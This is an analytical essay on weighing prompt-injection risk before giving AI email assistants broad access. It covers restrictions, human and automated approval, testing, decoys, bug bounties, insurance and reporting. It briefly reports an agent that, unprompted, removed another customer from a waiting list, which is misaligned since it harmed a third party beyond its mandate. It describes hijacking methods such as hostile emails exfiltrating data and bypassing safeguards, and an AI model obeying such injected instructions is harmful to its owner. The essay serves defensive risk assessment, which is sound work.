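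The test result could also be wrong. If the test cleared one in ten of the assistants that were easy to hijack, the restricted start would be worth $900 less, because each such mistake would cost the owner $45,000 over the remaining two and a half years.

### Where the answer comes from

Fisher and Hanemann assume that information arrives whatever the decision-maker does, through time or separate research. This assumption roughly holds for a popular assistant, since vendors, paid testers and contest participants will attack it whether or not one more person buys it. It may be false for a small company's invoice-sorting add-on. If nobody tests the add-on, a buyer who waits three years may know no more than at the start.

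The owner's own experience is a poor substitute for a test. In six months the assistant would encounter about one hostile email, and even if *s* were 20%, that email would have a four-in-five chance of failing. Six months without a successful attack should therefore raise the owner's confidence in the lower value of *s* only from 80% to 83%. The owner would learn much more about the benefit, *B*. The developers in the earlier study gained more from their tools as they practised, so someone who waits postpones that improvement.

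If every buyer waited, the public would learn less. Researchers could still attack the assistant in a laboratory, but there would be no record of its use, and the vendor would have fewer customers demanding test results. People who start with restrictions provide some of that record at less risk to themselves.

A buyer can also pay for a decisive test. In the example, such a test is worth up to $3,800 to an owner who already uses the restricted version, because it raises the expected total from $9,000 to $12,800. One household can't commission a serious test for that price, but a firm with 100 similar mailboxes could reasonably spend $380,000. Pindyck gives a comparable case, in which the first phase of a project costs $125 and has an even chance of showing that the rest is worthless. Because the company can stop after that phase, the whole project is worth $452.

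### What each restriction removes

Restrictions reduce the possible loss, but most also reduce the benefit. Common restrictions for a mailbox assistant are below. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, programs and websites the agent can reach.

| Restriction | What it takes from a hijacked assistant | What remains possible | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts only | Sending mail in the owner's name | A false account number in a draft, a deadline missing from a summary, or data leaking through an image or link | Reading and sending every draft |
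| Read-only access | Deleting or altering messages | Misleading the owner, or leaking data by another route | Filing and clearing mail by hand |
| Separate mailbox | Access to the main archive | Misuse of anything the owner forwards there | Forwarding mail, and replies that lack context |
| Sandbox | Access to the rest of the computer | Misuse of files and accounts inside it | Moving files in and out |

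How much a restriction helps depends on whether the agent can still reach what the user most needs to protect. A sandbox can protect a programmer's computer from a hijacked coding agent, but it does little for the user of a mailbox assistant, who has the most to lose in the mailbox the assistant needs to access.

Separate accounts also make an attack easier to trace. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other national cyber security bodies, recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. The agencies describe a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's authority to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent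 made every change.

The agencies also advise companies to use passwords and tokens that expire when a job is finished. Such a token might have prevented the tampered Cline release, which someone published with a token that Cline had failed to revoke.

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes Lockdown Mode, a setting that OpenAI introduced for organizations in February 2026 and extended to personal accounts in June. Lockdown Mode confines browsing to stored copies of web pages, so that no live request can carry data to an attacker. It also turns off agent mode, the research feature and file downloads, and limits images. OpenAI enforces these limits with ordinary software, so they still apply even if an injection completely fools the model.

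According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the setting blocks personal accounts from using live outside services or making changes through connected apps when either would conflict with its protections. An assistant meant to read new mail and send replies would probably lose most of its usefulness. Companies have more choice, because their administrators decide which apps stay available. OpenAI advises them against enabling any action whose effects an attacker might be able to see, even in a trusted app. It also says that data can still escape through enabled apps or newly discovered techniques, and that the setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, its coding agent.

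OpenAI wrote in February that most users did not need Lockdown Mode, which it had designed for people such as executives and security teams. Willison (2026) welcomed the personal version. Lockdown Mode removes one part of the lethal trifecta, the ability to send data out, without relying on the model to recognize an attack. Someone who keeps tax records in ChatGPT and only wants to ask questions about them loses little by turning it on.

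A restriction protects the owner only while it stays in place, and Anthropic's usage data suggest that many people gradually remove theirs. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Anthropic also reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with all approval requests turned off. In the three-year example, an owner who widened access after six months without waiting for the answer would expect less than a third of the $12,800.

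### Asking for approval

Many agents ask the user before they act. This seems to preserve most of their usefulness, but it may not keep a person in control. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. The research vendor changed only the text of the request, so approving it did no damage.

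Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Requiring both the tester and the check to approve would have stopped 943 commands, so human review would have added only six, or less than one percentage point.

The testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check performed equally well throughout.

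People approve 97% of Claude Code's requests in ordinary use. This alone doesn't show carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve nearly everything if nearly every command were harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work. They may do so for reasons other than safety, such as preferring a different design, but they evidently read the plans. A mailbox assistant might get more of its owner's attention if it asked only about a few unusual actions, such as sending an attachment to a new address.

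Anthropic was testing its own product, and the results supported a change it was about to make. The testers' own files were not at risk. Anthropic also doesn't say how often the automated check blocked harmless commands in the study, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, these problems probably don't explain all of the large gap between 13.6% and 89%.

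Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the automated check involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker, because users chose their own settings and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

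Suppose the mailbox assistant has the bad value of *s*, 20%, and loses its owner $20,000 a year. Approval would have to stop 75% of successful attacks to cut the loss to $5,000, the value of the benefit. If the study's rates applied to email, which nobody has shown, the expected loss would be $17,280 with human approval and $2,200 with the automated check. Real attackers would raise both losses, because they would make the harmful action look routine.

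### Official and professional advice

The joint guidance from the six agencies is more cautious than the three-year calculation. NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April 2026, and CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, on 1 May. The agencies want organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They recommend starting with little access, adding more in stages, and prioritizing containing risk and being able to reverse mistakes over efficiency. They also suggest first checking whether a repetitive task needs to be done.

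Taken literally, this rules out the assistant with access to a whole mailbox, since most archives contain something sensitive. It would allow an assistant that sorts newsletters in a separate account. The agencies wrote mainly for governments, industry and critical infrastructure, where one failure can affect many people, so their limit may be too strict for a private person with little to lose. They also rely heavily on human approval for actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting important records or sending data out of a network. Anthropic's study suggests that this will work only if approval requests are rare enough for people to read them.

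The UK's NCSC was one of the six agencies that issued the joint guidance, but its own summary, reprinted by New Business, has a different emphasis. The NCSC calls for "a cautious but practical approach" and expects significant benefits where tasks are repetitive, well understood and low in risk. It advises organizations to start small and plan for failure. This agrees with the joint guidance in practice, though readers of the summary are more likely to adopt a tool.

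Gartner, which advises businesses on technology, went further in December 2025 and told them to block AI browsers altogether. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists its reasons, including prompt injection, mistaken purchases and the loss of company data to outside AI services. Gartner thought organizations with little tolerance for risk might need a longer block. Thurrott's *Gartner* reports the company's view that understanding the risks would take "years, not months", and adds that no AI browser was then good at automating tasks. If so, businesses gave up little by waiting.

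Both the benefit and the attack success rate have changed since then. Claude Opus 5, for example, resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. That weakens the prompt injection argument for blocking AI browsers, but not Gartner's objection that a browser may send whatever is on the screen to an outside company. A business that blocked AI browsers in 2025 should reconsider each reason separately.

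Javvad Malik of the security training company KnowBe4 told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans rarely last and that he preferred to assess each service. Gartner had also suggested assessing the AI service behind a browser, but in TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*, Will Tran of the security company Spin.AI replies that vendors won't let customers inspect their models. Randolph Barr of Cequence Security warns in the same article that employees try AI browsers at home and bring the habit to work. A company that bans a tool may therefore miss unapproved use, and a restricted version that employees are willing to use could be safer.

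Advice to lawyers is closer to the joint guidance. A June 2026 article on the legal technology site LLRX recommends that lawyers limit agents to bounded, reversible tasks, prefer read-only access, keep confidential files separate, and forbid agents from sending or deleting anything on their own. The author sees no urgent need to adopt the most powerful agents this year. Lawyers have professional duties of confidentiality and supervision, and the author argues that if an agent sent a client's letters to a stranger, blaming the agent would not excuse the lawyer.

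The article also calculates that 10,000 attempts, each with a 0.01% chance of success, would produce at least one success 63% of the time. The arithmetic is right, but the 10,000 refers to hostile attempts, not all documents. If one email in 10,000 is hostile, a firm that receives 20,000 emails a year would take 5,000 years to receive 10,000 hostile ones. A firm that received 200 hostile emails a year would have about a 2% chance each year of at least one successful attack. For a lawyer who could lose a client and a licence, 2% may still be far too high.

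### A hobbyist, an accounting firm and a hospital

Suppose a hobbyist runs an assistant on an old laptop, with a mailbox that receives only newsletters and club announcements. The assistant is worth $500 a year in convenience and amusement, and a successful attack would cost $500 (both figures are invented). In the bad case, with two hostile emails a year and a 20% success rate, the expected loss is $200 a year. The hobbyist should go ahead even then, so waiting for an answer would not change the decision.

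That holds only while the set-up stays the same. A hobbyist who likes the assistant will be tempted to connect a main account, which could contain friends' letters and password resets. An agent can also harm a stranger, even when its owner has little to lose. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued advice to individuals after an agent, with no attacker involved, removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user wanted and could not reverse it. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* quotes the directorate's further advice not to give agents broad access or the authority to make decisions.

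The accounting firm, with $1 million at stake, should hardly ever grant full access. Even if *s* were 0.1%, two hostile emails a year would cost it $2,000 on average. Full access would then be worth $3,000 a year, no more than the restricted version. The firm could keep the restrictions whatever *s* is, provided they prevented all losses.

Because client data is involved, how well the restrictions work matters more than when the firm starts. If the restricted version still let through a tenth of the losses, the firm would do better to wait. With an 80% chance that *s* is 0.1% and a 20% chance that it is 20%, the remaining losses would average $8,160 a year, far more than the $3,000 benefit. The firm could still learn how useful the assistant is by testing it on invented client files in a mailbox not connected to its own.

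A hospital has to consider patients who never chose the agent and can't recover from some mistakes. It could let an agent draft a staff rota, because a manager can check the draft and restore yesterday's version, but mistakes by an agent that changes drug orders can't always be undone. Suppose that each year this second agent would save $1 million and meet 1,000 hostile instructions, and that each successful one would cause $10 million of harm (all figures are invented). The break-even success rate is 0.01%, and showing that *s* is below it would take about 30,000 independent attacks without a single success. Even then, the hospital would only have shown that the savings at least equal the harm to patients. Without waiting for any test results, the hospital could set its pharmacy software to reject dangerous doses, which would protect patients from errors by tired doctors as well as from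 a hijacked agent.

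## What evidence would settle whether a threat is realistic

In the three-year example, a decisive answer about *s*, the chance that a hostile instruction works, arrives after six months. In practice, a buyer sees a researcher's video, a vendor's test score or a friend's trouble-free experience, and people who already disagree can usually fit all of these to their own view. They would get further if they first wrote down exactly what they disagree about.

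### A claim that could turn out to be false

The claim that "the assistant could be hijacked" doesn't help a buyer much, because no number of failed attacks can disprove it, while one successful demonstration is enough to prove it. Herley points out that saying a bad outcome *can* happen rules out only what is impossible. He also objects to conditions such as "a sufficiently motivated attacker", because whenever an attack fails, someone can reply that the attacker wasn't motivated enough.

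A testable claim specifies six things. For the mailbox assistant, they might be:

- **Attacker:** a stranger who wants money and knows only the owner's address
- **Channel:** ordinary email
- **Access:** the whole mailbox and permission to send mail, at the vendor's default settings
- **Action:** sending private documents to the attacker
- **Loss:** $50,000 on average
- **Period:** the calendar year 2027

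The claim also needs a rate. The natural choice is the mailbox owner's break-even point, which is one successful attack per ten owners a year. The full claim is then: "During 2027, strangers' emails will cause this assistant to send out the private documents of at least one owner in ten, at an average cost of $50,000." For the accountant, the rate to test is one in 200. A threat can therefore be realistic for the accountant and unrealistic for the mailbox owner, even if they use the same product.

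Stating the user's request also helps. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks the reader to send a finished report to some address. An agent that sends the report has obeyed an injection if the user asked for a summary, but has done its job if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions. Two people watching the same test could therefore disagree about whether the attack worked, unless they had agreed on the request beforehand.

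### From design arguments to confirmed losses

Evidence distinguishes a realistic threat from an unrealistic one if we would be much more likely to see that evidence in one case than in the other. The table lists the main kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows | Who can get it, and at what cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument from the agent's design | An attack is possible | An agent without the necessary access can't do that particular harm | Anyone, for a few hours' reading |
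| Demonstration on a modified system | Some version has the weakness | Little about the product on sale | Researchers, in days or weeks |
| Demonstration on the product at default settings | Strangers could attack buyers until the vendor fixes it | Little, unless the number and quality of attempts are known | Researchers and bounty hunters, often in weeks |
| Independent adaptive testing of the buyer's own set-up | An estimate of *s* for this buyer | An upper limit on *s*, if the attacks resemble real ones | Firms that can pay skilled testers |
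| Decoy secrets and logs | Someone may be getting through now | Few attacks or few successes, if thieves would touch the decoys | Any owner cheaply, but one mailbox yields little data |
| Confirmed losses and the number of agents in use | The actual rate of harm | An upper limit on that rate | Vendors, insurers and regulators, over years |

A tool's design usually doesn't show whether *s* is large or small. The mailbox assistant has all three parts of the lethal trifecta whether it obeys 20% of hostile emails or 0.1%. Design is much stronger evidence against a threat than for one. If ordinary software gives the assistant no way to send anything out, a buyer can dismiss the threat of document theft without running any tests.

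*Not what you've signed up for* (2023), an early paper by Kai Greshake's team, shows that tests on a modified system can correctly identify a kind of danger without providing enough information to calculate a buyer's risk. To avoid attacking real applications, the team used synthetic ones and local web files opened beside Bing Chat. Their attacks often worked on the first draft, even with spelling mistakes. But they had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, and they found their success rate hard to measure because conversations with users vary so much. Two years later, EchoLeak worked on Copilot itself.

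The product on sale may also be more vulnerable than the researchers' version. *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an evaluation that used 143,745 queries and included 37 real applications. The real applications were more vulnerable than those used in research settings, and simple attack instructions were more effective than complex ones. A tester who tries only complex attacks could therefore miss a simple one that works.

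Testing the buyer's own set-up avoids this problem, but the tester still has to choose the attacks. Chang and colleagues, some of whom work at Microsoft's Security Response Center, sorted attacks by nine properties, each with two possible values, and then checked nine collections of test attacks. There are 144 ways to pair values from two different properties, and none of the collections had an example for 19 of them. Of the 36 pairings that combine two less common values, 15 were missing. One collection holds 208,095 distinct attacks on an email assistant but is organized around only four scenarios.

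These properties can serve as a checklist for testing an assistant that handles a mailbox. A test would include messages from a trusted colleague's account as well as from strangers, attacks split across several messages, instructions that take effect only if the owner later makes a certain request, and attempts to change what the assistant remembers. A test that ends after one summary would miss most delayed attacks. Chang and colleagues chose the collections for variety and did not survey every one, so other collections may contain some of the missing combinations.

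A test also needs runs without any attack. In *LongPIBench* (2026), a small open model did what the attacker wanted 3% of the time when reviewing papers with no injection, and never when summarizing email with no injection. Suppose an assistant leaves a deadline out of its summary in 12% of tests with a hostile email and 10% of tests without one. The attacks then account for only about two percentage points of the 12%.

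### Decoys in a working mailbox

An owner can put a false bank password or tax file in the mailbox and watch for anyone using it. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a similar trap for agents, which adds tools with no legitimate use to the agent's tool list. It treats any call to one of these tools as a confirmed injection, with 100% precision. That seems too confident, since agents also misuse tools when nobody is attacking them. Such a call is a good reason to read the logs, which may show whether the agent had just processed a stranger's message.

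Decoys have a large advantage over laboratory tests because real attackers supply the attacks. Suppose a company has 1,000 mailboxes, each receives two hostile emails a year, and half of successful thieves try the decoy. The company should expect 200 alarms a year if *s* is 20%, but only one if *s* is 0.1%. A single month without an alarm would practically rule out 20%. An individual owner learns much less, because even if *s* were 20%, one mailbox would have about an 81% chance of going a year without an alarm.

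The absence of alarms could also mean that nobody sent any hostile mail. The company therefore has to search its incoming messages to find out whether the assistant resisted attacks or never received any. A decoy also catches only attackers who want what it imitates, so a fake bank password would miss one who uses the mailbox to send false invoices.

### Fifty failed attacks

The owner in the three-year example began with a 20% probability that *s* is 20% and an 80% probability that it is 0.1%. Suppose a tester sends the assistant 50 independent attacks and all of them fail. If the attacks resemble real ones, the chance that all 50 fail is 0.8⁵⁰, or about one in 70,000, when *s* is 20%, and 95% when *s* is 0.1%. The owner's probability that *s* is 20% should therefore fall from 20% to about one in 270,000.

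But the test may be uninformative. The tester may have used old techniques or left out the kind of message that real attackers would send, in which case all 50 attacks would fail whatever *s* is. If *w* is the probability of this, the chance that all 50 fail is *w* + (1 − *w*) × 0.8⁵⁰ for the higher value of *s* and *w* + (1 − *w*) × 0.999⁵⁰ for the lower one. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(s = 20\% \mid \text{50 failures}) = \frac{0.2\,[\,w + (1-w)\,0.8^{50}\,]}{0.2\,[\,w + (1-w)\,0.8^{50}\,] + 0.8\,[\,w + (1-w)\,0.999^{50}\,]}$$

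With *w* at 30%, the result is 7.2%. For other values of *w*, the table gives the probability that *s* is 20%. All the figures are invented.

| Chance that the test is uninformative | After 10 failures | After 50 failures | After 500 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6% | 0.0004% | practically zero |
| 10% | 4.7% | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| 30% | 8.6% | 7.2% | 9.4% |
| 50% | 12.2% | 11.4% | 13.5% |

Once there is a real chance that the test is uninformative, extra attacks add very little evidence. Halving that chance would help far more than running ten times as many attacks. The probability rises slightly between 50 and 500 failures because an assistant with an *s* of 0.1% would have let at least one of 500 realistic attacks through about 39% of the time, so 500 straight failures suggest that the test is uninformative. The rise depends on considering only two values of *s* and would shrink if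 the owner also thought that *s* might be close to zero.

The tester can lower *w* by sending the same attacks to an older or unprotected assistant. If the attacks fail there too, they were probably too weak to reveal anything. If many succeed, the tester is at least competent, though attackers may use different methods next year.

With *w* at 30%, the 50 failed attacks reduce the mailbox owner's expected loss from about $4,100 a year to about $1,500, well below the $5,000 benefit. The accountant's expected loss is still about $31,000. The 50 failed attacks would justify full access only if the accountant were about 97% sure that they resembled real ones. The rule of three is valid only if they did, so it can't be used to answer this objection.

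### Demonstrations, clean scores and lucky friends

A demonstration often leaves out how many attempts came before it. Suppose a researcher tried 1,000 attacks and published a video of one that worked. At least one success was practically certain if the success rate per attempt, *s*, is 20%, but there was also a 63% chance of one if *s* is 0.1%. Someone who gave the higher rate a 20% probability and the lower rate the other 80% should therefore raise the probability of the higher rate only to 28%. The video is still good evidence that the attack exists, and if others can repeat it, they can use it on every owner until the vendor fixes the flaw. The buyer should ask how often the attack works, on which version of the tool and with what access.

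A vendor's score of zero, by contrast, may understate the risk. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) found, as Nasr and colleagues did, that published defences were less successful than their developers had reported. A vendor chooses which tests to run and which results to publish, and it may have tested a different set-up from the buyer's. A buyer who puts *w* at 50% for these reasons should lower the probability of the worse value only from 20% to about 11% after 50 failed attacks, and thousands more failed attacks wouldn't lower it further.

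Not knowing anyone who has lost anything is also weak evidence that the threat is unrealistic. Suppose a buyer has 20 friends who have each used the assistant for a year and received two hostile emails. If *s* were 20%, about eight of those 40 emails would lead to successful attacks. If only one victim in 20 notices an attack and mentions it, the buyer would have a 67% chance of hearing nothing. Hearing nothing would therefore lower the probability of this worse value of *s* from 20% to 14%. It would be stronger evidence if each friend had planted a decoy to detect attacks.

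### Bounties

Many companies pay outsiders who report flaws, and their terms indicate what they accept as a real attack. In *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), OpenAI offered rewards for "a realistic attack path" that could expose a user's data, and said it had not yet seen attackers adopt the technique to any significant extent. OpenAI can monitor its own products, so its statement was useful evidence about *a*, the share of hostile items. But the statement dates from November 2025, before researchers found criminals selling injection tools.

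OpenAI (2026) announced a separate program in March with a stricter condition. An injection qualifies only if it makes a victim's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information at least 50% of the time. This excludes attacks that worked only by luck, so an accepted report is better evidence than an ordinary video. But it also excludes an attack that works 20% of the time, which is four times the mailbox owner's break-even success rate, so a year without a qualifying report would not show that the assistant is safe enough to buy.

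Meta has published the results of its bug bounty as well as the terms. According to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*, Meta paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings about its Muse agent, out of more than 630 submissions. One researcher received $90,000 for a malicious web page that got the agent to take actions its safeguards should have blocked. Meta says its classifiers now detect that attack and 100 variations, but it has not published an independent check. The largest award, $300,000, was for an ordinary authentication flaw.

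About nine in ten submissions to Meta were not counted as valid findings, so the number of reports a company receives is a poor measure of danger. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 because of unreliable reports, many of them written with AI. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* mentions this while covering OpenAI's decision in November to raise its rewards. OpenAI now adds 15% for a reproducible demonstration. In its example, a flaw that lets someone take over a ChatGPT account with one click would earn $51,577 instead of $6,500. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the new maximum for exceptional findings.

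An unclaimed reward can be evidence of safety if it is large enough to attract good attackers. Someone who could find a qualifying attack by spending a few thousand dollars would have good reason to claim a $90,000 reward. Smaller unclaimed rewards are weaker evidence. TechRadar's *This security company is offering $10,000* describes a challenge in which Cato Networks will pay that sum to each of the first three people to compromise an agent protected by its new product. If nobody wins, a buyer would still need to know how many people tried, for how long and with what access. A criminal who expected to earn more from victims would also have no reason to enter.

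### Insurance exclusions and reporting duties

Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so they have reason to exclude AI from a policy both when they expect large losses and when they have no idea what to expect. According to IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, they need distinctive claims to come in over time before they can decide what a policy should cover. An exclusion in 2026 may therefore reflect missing data, though a buyer might take it as a warning.

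The best-known exclusions concern AI generally, not hijacked mailboxes in particular. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three standard clauses that exclude bodily injury, property damage or advertising-related injury caused by generative AI from general liability coverage. A broader exclusion from the insurer Berkley applies to policies for directors, professional errors and fiduciaries. In July, nobody knew how many insurers would use the standard clauses, and no court had interpreted them in a leading case.

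Cyber insurance policies have changed less. Insurers told Reuters that they were mostly clarifying their wording, though some were discussing exclusions for a failure that hits many customers at once (Claims Journal, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, 2026). Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) also finds that AI exclusions are not yet common in cyber policies. An insurer could still dispute a claim over a hijacked agent, because many policies require unauthorized access and the agent uses access that its owner deliberately gave it. Such a dispute would be about the policy's wording and would not show how often agents are hijacked.

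*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using what insurers state publicly. None of the 26 expressly covers or excludes the lethal trifecta. The researchers suggest that insurers ask about an agent's access before pricing the risk. A discount for owners who remove one part of the trifecta would be more informative than an exclusion, especially if the insurer based the discount on claims.

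The difference in price between the same insurance policy with and without the agent would be even better evidence, once insurers have enough claims to set prices reliably. If an insurer with good data charged an extra $300 a year to cover a $50,000 loss, it would presumably expect fewer than six losses a year per 1,000 owners, well below the 100 per 1,000 at which the mailbox owner breaks even.

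If organizations have to report security incidents, a lack of reports could be evidence that attacks rarely cause harm. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organizations to report many breaches of personal data to a regulator, describing what happened and roughly how many people it affected. Suppose hijacked assistants harm an average of ten firms a year. If firms report half of these cases, the probability of a year without any reports is 0.7%. If they report one in 100, the probability is 90%, so a year without reports would be almost no evidence that the harm is rare.

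The duty to report data breaches currently has limited value for someone choosing an assistant. It doesn't cover a purely private mailbox, a firm can't report a theft it hasn't noticed, and regulators don't publish every report. A report can also describe the stolen data accurately without mentioning that an agent sent it. Regulators could help by asking whether an agent was involved and publishing the yearly totals. To turn those totals into a rate, vendors would also have to publish how many agents were in use.

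### Agreeing on a test in advance

Suppose a firm's office manager wants the mailbox assistant and its security officer doesn't. The manager thinks there is a 5% chance that *s* is 20%, and the officer thinks there is a 50% chance. Both think *s* is 0.1% if it isn't 20%. They accept the earlier figures of two hostile emails a year, a $50,000 loss and a $5,000 benefit, so full access is worthwhile if the chance that *s* is 20% is below about 25%. They agree to commission 50 independent attacks and think there is a 10% chance that the test will be uninformative.

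| Result | Manager's probability that *s* is 20% | Officer's probability that *s* is 20% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 5% | 50% | They disagree |
| No successes | 0.5% | 9.5% | Both accept full access |
| Five or more successes | over 99% | over 99% | Both reject full access |

After 50 failures, the officer is still much more worried about prompt injection than the manager is, but they now agree on whether to buy the tool.

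One to four successes would fit neither of their values well. A single success in 50 is compatible, at the 95% level, with an *s* anywhere from 0.05% to about 11%, which includes the break-even rate of 5%. Because the manager will be tempted to call one success a fluke and the officer to call it proof, they should agree beforehand that one to four successes means restricted access and a larger test.

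The officer should help choose the attacks. If the manager or the vendor chose them, the officer might see a 50% chance that the test is uninformative. Fifty failed attacks would then lower the officer's probability only to 34%, which is still too high for full access, so the firm would have paid for a test that couldn't change the decision. In return, the manager can insist on runs without an attack, a realistic set of everyday tasks and a fixed number of attempts, so that the testers can't keep trying until something works.

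They also need to decide how long to rely on the result. A new model, a new connection to the accounting software or a credible report of a new technique could make it out of date. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes refining security claims through counterexamples, much as scientists refine theories. If someone later hijacked the assistant through a calendar invitation, which neither the manager nor the officer had thought to test, the firm could still rely on the result for ordinary email and turn off calendar access until it had tested that too.
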